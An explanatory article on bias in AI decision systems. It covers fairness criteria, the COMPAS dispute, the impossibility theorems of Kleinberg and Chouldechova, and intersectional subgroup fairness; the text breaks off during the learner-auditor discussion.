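# Reducing Bias in AI Systems and the Dispute over Which Fairness Criterion to Use

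## What bias, fairness criteria and intersectionality mean

Bias in an AI system is a systematic and arguably unjust difference in how the system treats or affects social groups, such as women and men. Debiasing means trying to reduce that difference by changing the system's data, training or outputs. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use software to make predictions about people, and a biased prediction can lead them to deny someone a loan or a job, or to jail someone.

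Before debiasing a system, an engineer has to decide what should be equal. A fairness criterion defines this as a precise condition that the system must meet to count as fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Most compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race on which the law or a norm forbids discrimination. Researchers in educational testing developed criteria closely related to today's in the 1960s and 1970s.

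### From data to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its records list each past borrower's features (income, credit history, years in the current job) and outcome (repaid or not). A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect features to outcomes, and produces a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a score. The ideal score would be the probability that someone with exactly those features repays. Real systems only approximate it, because no bank has records of enough people with every possible combination of features.

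The bank turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and approving everyone above it. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If refusing a good borrower costs as much as approving a bad one, the bank does best to approve anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half. These costs are rarely so even in lending, and *Classification* uses an example in which a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. Approving an applicant who repays with probability $p$ then brings an expected gain of $p - 6(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 6/7, about 86%.

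The table shows a hypothetical bank that sets its threshold at one half. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups, called blue and green.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 45 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 15 | 10 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 10 | 15 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 30 | 45 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
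| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. Here, 60 of the 100 blue applicants and 40 of the 100 green applicants would repay. The true positive rate is the share the bank approves among applicants who would repay (45 of 60 blue and 30 of 40 green). The false positive rate is the share it approves among those who would default (10 of 40 blue and 15 of 60 green).

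"Positive" means the favourable outcome here. In a system that predicts crime or illness, the positive prediction is usually the unwelcome one, so a false positive harms the person instead of favouring them. Readers of this literature often confuse the two meanings. The table also shows whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, which a real bank never finds out.

### The criteria

In the formulas, $A$ is the protected attribute, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 for repaying), $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 for approval) and $S$ is the score. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

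**Demographic parity** requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{blue}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{green})$$

The bank approves 55% of blue applicants and 45% of green ones, so it fails demographic parity. It would pass a looser version, the American four-fifths rule, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, because 45 is 82% of 55. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces this rule to the same intuition as demographic parity. *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, a Dalhousie University course page, recommends demographic parity where the opportunity itself should be spread evenly, such as seeing a job advertisement, or where unequal base rates reflect past discrimination and not a real difference in ability.

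The standard objection to demographic parity is that it ignores who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Our bank could reach parity by approving ten more green applicants, chosen at random from the 55 it refused, but about eight of the ten would default. A perfect predictor would approve exactly the people who repay, 60 blue and 40 green. Weerts, in *Group Fairness Metrics*, notes that such a predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

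**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, applies the comparison only to qualified people:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{blue}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{green})$$

Those who would repay get the loan equally often, whatever their group. The bank meets this, at 75% in both.

**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for unqualified people, so that both error rates match:

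$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{blue}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{green}) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The bank meets this as well, since its false positive rate is 25% for both groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues saw a practical benefit in that, because a decision-maker who predicts badly for one group can no longer leave that group to bear the consequences, and so has a reason to collect better data about it. The weakness of both criteria is that they rely on the recorded outcome $Y$ to measure who deserves the decision. If the record reflects an injustice, equal error rates against it achieve little.

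**Calibration** concerns the score and not the decision. It requires that a given score mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=\text{blue}) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=\text{green}) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Calibration requires that if 70% of blue applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, 70% of green applicants with that score do too. A bank that sets one threshold for everybody needs this, because otherwise the threshold would mean a different risk in each group. In the 1960s, the psychologist T. Anne Cleary used a similar criterion to check the SAT, the American college admission test, for racial bias. A test met her criterion if knowing a student's group did not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the score.

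Ordinary training also often produces calibration within groups. *Classification* describes a model trained on census data from California, Texas and Florida to predict income. Without any adjustment, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. *Classification* concludes that requiring calibration may change little about how people build these systems. However, calibration within groups generally fails when a model's features give no clue to group membership.

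**Predictive parity** requires that among people with a positive prediction, the same share in every group truly have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=\text{blue}) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=\text{green})$$

The bank also fails this criterion, because 82% of its approved blue applicants repay (45 of 55), compared with 67% of its approved green applicants (30 of 45). *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments, notes that healthcare increasingly prioritizes this criterion.

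Predictive parity is different from calibration, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the bank's approved blue applicants mostly scored around 0.8 and its approved green applicants around 0.67. Every score could be accurate and predictive parity would still fail, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't record how far above the threshold each person scored.

So the same decisions about these 200 people satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but fail demographic parity and predictive parity. When base rates differ between the groups, some conflict of this kind is provably almost unavoidable.

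**Equal treatment** means one rule for everyone, with protected attributes left out of the decision. If $f$ is the bank's rule and $x$ an applicant's other features, then

$$f(x, \text{blue}) = f(x, \text{green}) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use the term "anti-classification" for the rule that a model may not use certain features, such as group membership. They also raise the problem of permitted features that correlate strongly with the forbidden ones. The rival ideal, equal impact, calls for similar results or error rates across groups, even if that requires adjusting for group membership. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are all versions of it.

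Two further criteria concern how individuals are treated. Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar decisions, so it depends on someone's measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness, as defined in *I think this is fair* (2025), requires that a person receive the same decision they would have received if they had belonged to a different demographic group.

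The eight counts at the top of the table are enough to check demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, so even an outsider who cannot look inside the system can apply these criteria easily. But the counts can be identical when gaps between groups have different causes, and the criteria cannot distinguish such cases. *Classification* gives the example of two employers with the same gap in acceptance rates, where one gap comes from a manager's spite and the other from an inequality in society that long preceded the application.

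### Where bias enters, and where debiasing can act

Bias can enter an AI system through the sample of people in its training data. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the people it has records of, and if few of them are women, it will usually make more mistakes about women. *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, a guide from Stanford's Gendered Innovations project, therefore advises developers to publish the gender, ethnicity, age and location of the people in a training set.

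Labels can also introduce bias. If managers at a firm have underrated women for years, the label "rated a good employee" reflects their prejudice, and a system that predicts it accurately will repeat that prejudice. Even an accurate label can mislead. *Classification* cites research on the "glass cliff", which found that firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when the firm is already struggling. A data set of chief executives and company results would accurately record the poor results, but not whether the company was already struggling when the chief executive took over.

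A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Gendered Innovations gives occupation and single-parent status as proxies for gender. Weak proxies can be informative in combination. Visiting the website Pinterest once had a small correlation with being female in the United States, which was useless on its own, but a full browsing history contains many such hints and together they can identify gender fairly well. Even photographs of the retina reveal gender with very high accuracy. Deleting the gender column therefore tends to work poorly. Hardt and colleagues call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective because the algorithm can rebuild the missing attribute from the remaining features. Proxies are also a problem for equal treatment as a criterion, since a rule can satisfy the formula exactly and still sort people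 by gender.

Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict. A hospital wants to know which patients need care, but spending is easier to measure than need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019, in a case that Gendered Innovations describes, that predicting health costs instead of health needs produces racial bias when less money is spent on one racial group's care. Milder versions of the problem are common. In lending, for example, who counts as having defaulted depends on the definition used. The American Federal Reserve data that researchers often use counts anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account, or who acquired a public record item or a new collection account.

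Engineers can reduce bias before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by transforming the features so that they no longer carry information about the protected attribute. Any model then trained on those features will satisfy demographic parity, whatever its purpose. During training, they can build the fairness criterion into the objective that the algorithm optimises. This can preserve the most accuracy, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process. After training, they can adjust the outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to reach equalized odds this way using only the score and the protected attribute, so a bank can apply the method to a scoring system it bought from someone else. The drawback is that separate thresholds for blue and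 green applicants violate equal treatment by definition.

### Intersectionality

The examples so far compare groups along one attribute at a time. Intersectionality is the thesis that systems of oppression such as racism and sexism interlock and produce disadvantages that neither produces alone. The term comes from the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) argued that discrimination law worked along a "single axis". In her account, courts pictured sex discrimination as what happens to white women and race discrimination as what happens to Black men, so the law protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of either group.

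Crenshaw's leading example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over its St. Louis plant. The figures here come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 more as production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, for a total of 155 in a workforce of about 8,500. Black women made up nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis. In January 1974, during a recession, the company dismissed workers under a "last hired, first fired" rule agreed with the union. The dismissals reached back to workers hired in May 1968 and included every Black woman in production.

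The women argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the old exclusion. The trial court considered sex and race separately. It found no past sex discrimination that the rule could perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although those women were white. It thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race case against the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The court said they could claim sex discrimination or race discrimination, "but not a combination of both", which would amount to a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but after two new Supreme Court decisions it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back.

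Crenshaw compared the plaintiffs' position to standing at an intersection. Traffic can come from either road or from both at once, and when the skid marks do not show which driver caused the injury, people tend to hold no driver responsible. Some of the harm to Black women resembles what white women suffer, some resembles what Black men suffer, and some combines the two. But Crenshaw argued that Black women also face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not just the sum of sex and race discrimination.

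In a second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. It would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She was left with statistics on Black women alone, and the company employed very few. Promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a gap. Testing software on combinations of attributes raises the same problem, because narrower groups contain fewer people and so provide weaker statistical evidence.

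In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins extended the argument from the courts to society as a whole. She introduced the matrix of domination, the way power is organised in a society so that oppressions of race, class, gender and other kinds arise and sustain one another. The same person can be privileged in one respect and subordinate in another. A white woman, for example, may be privileged by race and subordinate by gender. Collins and Sirma Bilge later distinguished four domains in which this power operates. *„Intersektionale Algorithmen?“* (Decker and Leicht-Scholten, 2024) lists them as structural, disciplinary, cultural and interpersonal. The St. Louis plant offers examples of at least two. Missouri's laws limiting women's working hours, which General Motors cited to explain why it had hired so few women, belong to the structural domain of laws and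 institutions. The seniority rule belongs to the disciplinary domain, in which organisations manage people through routine procedures that look neutral.

Computer scientists usually treat intersectionality more narrowly, as subgroup fairness, which applies a fairness criterion to combinations of attributes. A bank, for example, must match its true positive rates across Black women, Black men, white women and white men, not just between the sexes and between the races. The formulas barely change, because $A$ can stand for a combination of attributes as easily as for a single one. *Classification* makes this extension in one sentence and concedes in the next that it does not address the distinctive disadvantages Crenshaw described. Decker and Leicht-Scholten go further and call the label "intersectional" misleading for such methods, because the methods count subgroups and leave out the power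 relations that put people in them.

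## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

The conflict between fairness criteria became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the newsroom ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, answered that the scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both sides were right about the numbers, and within months researchers proved that a risk score can almost never meet both sides' criteria at once.

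### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a risk score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested these scores. They obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, assigned in 2013 and 2014, limited the analysis to people scored before trial, and searched court and jail records for new arrests in the two years after scoring. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is therefore someone who scored 5 or more but had no new arrest in those two years.

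| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

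ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black ones. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows precision (also called positive predictive value), the share of positive predictions that come true. Predictive parity requires precision to be equal across groups, and it was nearly equal, at 63% and 59%.

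Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in a reply that its successor, equivant, now hosts on its website as *Response to ProPublica*. It called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica granted that more Black defendants would be expected to score high, but pointed out that COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants higher risk when 39% did. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a score might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's.

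Northpointe also objected that the reporters should not have counted medium scores. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, counting only high scores widened the gap, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be in the high-risk group. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious flaw. ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore probably too high. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

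### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether any score could satisfy both sides. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
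- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equalized odds for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or if the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs only school algebra. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of its members without the outcome, and $y$ the average score of its members with it. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal $p$, since at every score level the score matches the share of people who have the outcome. But the group's average score is also a weighted average of $x$ and $y$, so

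$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

Unless $y$ is exactly 1, we can divide and get

$$\frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, so the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. The criteria can then all hold only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, meaning everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

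If the groups have equal base rates, the conflict disappears, and even an uninformative score that gives everyone the shared base rate satisfies all the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't depend on how the score is computed. It applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software, and using group membership to compute the score doesn't remove the conflict.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is $p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$, where $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true and false positive rates. If both groups share the same $TPR$ and $FPR$, their approval rates differ by

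$$(p_a - p_b)(TPR - FPR)$$

For the bank with blue and green applicants, this is $(0.6-0.4)(0.75-0.25) = 0.10$, the gap between its approval rates of 55% and 45%. The gap closes only if base rates are equal or if the bank approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which would make its decisions no better than random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) starts from each criterion in turn and works out what else is needed for both to hold.

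Demographic parity for scores also conflicts with calibration, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. So when base rates differ, no two of these three criteria can hold together, except for perfect or useless predictors. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives all three conflicts from one equation. It also notes that in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had already shown that several definitions of fairness are incompatible.

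### Chouldechova's identity

Courts and banks usually act on a yes-or-no classification. For these classifications, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula that makes the conflict easy to calculate. The formula follows from counting people in a group of size $n$ with base rate $p$.

1. The number with the outcome is $pn$. The classifier flags a share $TPR$ of them, which gives $pn \cdot TPR$ true positives.
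2. The number without the outcome is $(1-p)n$. The classifier flags a share $FPR$ of them, which gives $(1-p)n \cdot FPR$ false positives.
3. Precision, written $PPV$ for positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true positives. For each true positive there are therefore $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false positives. At a precision of 75%, that is one false positive for every three true ones.

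Putting these together gives $(1-p)n \cdot FPR = pn \cdot TPR \cdot (1-PPV)/PPV$, and dividing both sides by $(1-p)n$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Chouldechova writes the last factor, the true positive rate, as $1-FNR$, where $FNR$ is the false negative rate. If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

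Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 400 of the women and 600 of the men are creditworthy. The bank's decisions have a precision of 75% and a true positive rate of 75% for both groups. The bank approves 300 of the creditworthy women, who make up three quarters of the 400 women it approves. The other 100 come from the 600 women who are not creditworthy, so the false positive rate for women is 16.7%. The bank approves 600 men, 450 of whom are creditworthy. The other 150 come from the 400 men who are not creditworthy, so the false positive rate for men is 37.5%. A man who is not creditworthy is therefore more than twice as likely to get a loan as a woman who is not.

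The bank can fix this only by giving up something else. The table shows three ways the bank could treat the men while leaving its treatment of women unchanged.

| | Women | Men: equal precision and true positive rate | Men: equal true and false positive rates | Men: equal precision and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 16.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
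| Precision | 75% | 75% | 87.1% | 75% |
| Number approved | 400 | 600 | 517 | 267 |

With equalized odds, in the third column of figures, 87% of approved men repay, compared with 75% of approved women, so a man could complain that the bank demanded more of him. In the last column, the bank turns away two thirds of the creditworthy men. Any two of the three rates can match between men and women. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) applied this kind of analysis to seven common measures and found 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which no further measure could be added.

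Applying the identity to COMPAS shows how much of the disputed gap comes from base rates alone. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, precision was 61% and the true positive rate was 63%. If COMPAS had achieved those figures for each race, its false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The real gap was somewhat wider, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%). Chouldechova found that precision was roughly equal for the two races at every cutoff from 4 upwards, while error rates were unequal at every cutoff, so choosing a different cutoff between low and high risk would not have settled the dispute.

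### What small tolerances allow

Both proofs concern exact equality, which hardly anyone requires in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. But their theorem doesn't give the largest difference in base rates that is compatible with a tolerance of, for example, five percentage points.

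Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to measure this. They began with the case where the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy must each match to within a tolerance $\gamma$. If the base rates differ by $\epsilon_p$, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the requirement is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\epsilon_p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\epsilon_p^2}$$

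For a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate difference of 20 points, this comes to 75%. Some of those pairs describe terrible models, such as those with both error rates at 90%, so the figure measures what is mathematically possible, not how many good models there are.

Bell and colleagues then replaced accuracy with precision, which is harder to analyze and is the measure in Chouldechova's identity. No simple formula exists for this case, so they divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and had a computer count the combinations that satisfied the criteria. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

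Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute from five data sets, covering school exams in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census data from New York. For each combination, they searched for a list of people that a decision-maker could select while keeping all three rates close across groups and losing no precision. They found such a list for 29 of the 32. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27% for rural students and under 9% for urban ones. The rate of long commutes in New York differed even more by race, by almost 21 percentage points, but a suitable list existed as long as it covered between 5% and 55% of people. The base rates there were closer to 50%, which seems to help.

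This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search used the recorded outcomes. If a suitable list exists, some model could in principle select it, but perhaps only by memorising the list. A bank has to choose using applicants' features, before it knows who will repay. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, partly address it with an optimisation method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, the method improved all three with little loss of performance.

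There is also a question of how to measure a small difference. Suppose the bank with 1,000 women and 1,000 men can afford only a tenth as many loans, and approves 40 women and 60 men at the same precision of 75%. Its false positive rates fall to 1.7% and 3.75%. They now differ by about 2 points, well within a 5-point tolerance, yet a man who is a bad risk is still 2.25 times as likely to get a loan as a woman who is. By Chouldechova's identity, this ratio depends only on the base rates so long as precision and true positive rates match:

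$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6} = 2.25$$

A decision-maker who selects few cases can therefore meet a tolerance stated in percentage points without bringing the groups' rates any closer in relative terms. Bell and colleagues found that shorter lists make their criteria easier to meet, which they attributed to the higher precision of selecting only the safest cases. The arithmetic above suggests that part of the effect arises because small rates can differ by only a few percentage points. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves further lower limits on disparities between groups. It measures unfairness as a ratio, partly because ratios stay meaningful when the outcome is rare.

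For demographic parity combined with equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give the exact price of a tolerance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in approval rates and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

$$|TPR - FPR| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}$$

The left side measures how well the decisions separate people with the outcome from people without it. If base rates differ by 20 points and the two gaps add up to 10 points, this separation can be at most 50 points. The bank with blue and green applicants is exactly at this limit. If base rates differ by 45 points, as they did between women and men in the Bangladeshi diabetes data, and the gaps still add up to 10 points, the separation can be at most 22 points, which would be poor for a diagnostic test.

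### Extensions and ways around the theorems

One way around the conflict uses the difference between a score and a decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker, applying one rule to everyone, to decisions with equal error rates if the score is designed for that purpose. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem because the equality is in the decisions, not in the average scores. But the decisions will generally not be the most accurate ones, and by Chouldechova's identity they still violate predictive parity.

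Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax in full, after weighing the cost of complying against its effect on how the authority classifies them. Let $r$ be the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable classification than with an unfavourable one. Complying raises the chance of that classification from $FPR$ to $TPR$, so a person complies if the cost is no more than

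$$r \times (TPR - FPR)$$

The designer can therefore first equalise error rates by adding randomness to the decisions, then raise the stakes for the group that complies less until its base rate matches the other group's. Predictive parity then holds too.

This approach requires the same decision to have different consequences for different groups. Suppose complying costs everyone in one group one unit more than it costs their counterparts in the other, and $TPR - FPR$ is 0.5. Equal base rates then require stakes two units higher for the first group, perhaps through a larger fine. Penn and Patty note that governments already do something similar when they scale fines to income. Equal stakes can sometimes equalise base rates, but not when one group faces higher costs across the board, which is how they model structural disadvantage. The approach also cannot help where the behaviour lies in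 the past or is not a choice, as with a criminal record or a diagnosis. They describe their result as consistent with the impossibility theorems because it creates one of the two exceptions, equal base rates.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, a different trade-off that people often confuse with this one. Moving a threshold exchanges one error for the other, but a better model can reduce both. In Chouldechova's identity, higher precision lowers the false positive rate at any given true positive rate. It is therefore worth improving a model before arguing about criteria. Doing so reduces the number of people the conflict affects, though the ratio of 2.25 shows that the conflict remains. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues more generally that people can build responsible systems even when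 metrics are inconsistent, citing the work on approximate fairness.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair. Each criterion on the list compares the average of some quantity, such as the share approved, between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, one can construct another quantity whose averages differ, even when the system meets every criterion on the list and base rates are equal. The result depends on counting any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, which is a much broader notion than most people have in mind. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure.

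Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that if base rates differ, features that guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds contain no information about the outcome. This result matters more for debiasing than their first, because it limits what engineers can achieve by transforming the features before training. They trained three well-known kinds of "fair features" on income data and COMPAS. All three stayed within the limit given by the inequality above, but most fell well short of it, so those methods gave up more predictive power than the inequality requires.

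### What the proofs leave open

Northpointe and ProPublica could both accept these proofs and still disagree about COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Because the theorems rule out satisfying all the criteria at once, someone has to choose among them, and that choice requires ethical arguments about what the groups are owed.

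The mathematics can show whom each choice disadvantages. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum sentence and every low-risk defendant the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. If those sentences are 12 months apart, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not.

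If a probation service used the same scores to decide who gets help, defendants wrongly rated high risk would receive support instead of a longer sentence, and reoffenders rated low risk would have reason to complain. In the Broward data, COMPAS rated 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones low risk, so the higher error rate would disadvantage white defendants. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest choosing the criterion to suit the setting, so a court might prioritize error rates and an employer the share of each group that it hires. Their theorems don't imply this approach, and someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for every defendant would choose a different criterion for courts.

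## The mathematics of fairness for intersecting groups

A bank can approve women and men at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, while refusing every Black woman who applies. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that approves all Black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. The table applies this example to a bank with 100 applicants from each of the four groups.

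| Approved | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The bank approves 50% of applicants of each gender and each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes. If half the people in each of the four combinations of gender and race would repay, it also satisfies equalized odds for each attribute. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

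Less extreme versions occur with real data. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) examined a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. Among people who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, and for 1.0% of white and 2.6% of nonwhite candidates. Both gaps are less than threefold. When the comparison combined race and gender, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.5%, a 27-fold difference, and in some subgroups the rate was higher for women than for men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues, which found that common debiasing methods often equalise rates for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

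No imperfect system can achieve equal rates for every conceivable group, because the people it misjudges, such as applicants a bank wrongly refuses, are themselves a group. A workable criterion therefore has to limit which groups count, for example to those that a simple rule can pick out using protected attributes.

### The learner-auditor game

Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness to a group $g$ by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and everyone's. A system passes if this product is at most some tolerance $\gamma$ for every group:

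$$P(g) \times \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g)\,\right| \le \gamma$$

In the table, Black women are a quarter of applicants and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the average, so the product of the two is 0.125. A second version of the measure compares false positive rates, and a group's size in that version includes only its members without the outcome.

An auditor can check a few groups one by one. But ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups, including those based on only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age. Thirty attributes define about 200 trillion, so the auditor needs a way to find the worst-treated group without listing them all.

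Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory. If a bank mistreats a group, membership of the group helps to predict the bank's decisions. Someone who guesses that the bank in the table refuses Black women and approves everyone else is right about 300 of the 400 applicants, whereas someone who guesses from gender alone is right about only half. In general, when a bank approves half of all applicants, the best guess based on a single group is right with probability

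$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times P(g) \times \text{gap}$$

which for Black women in the table is $0.5 + 2 \times 0.125 = 0.75$. Finding a mistreated group therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts the decisions from protected attributes better than chance.

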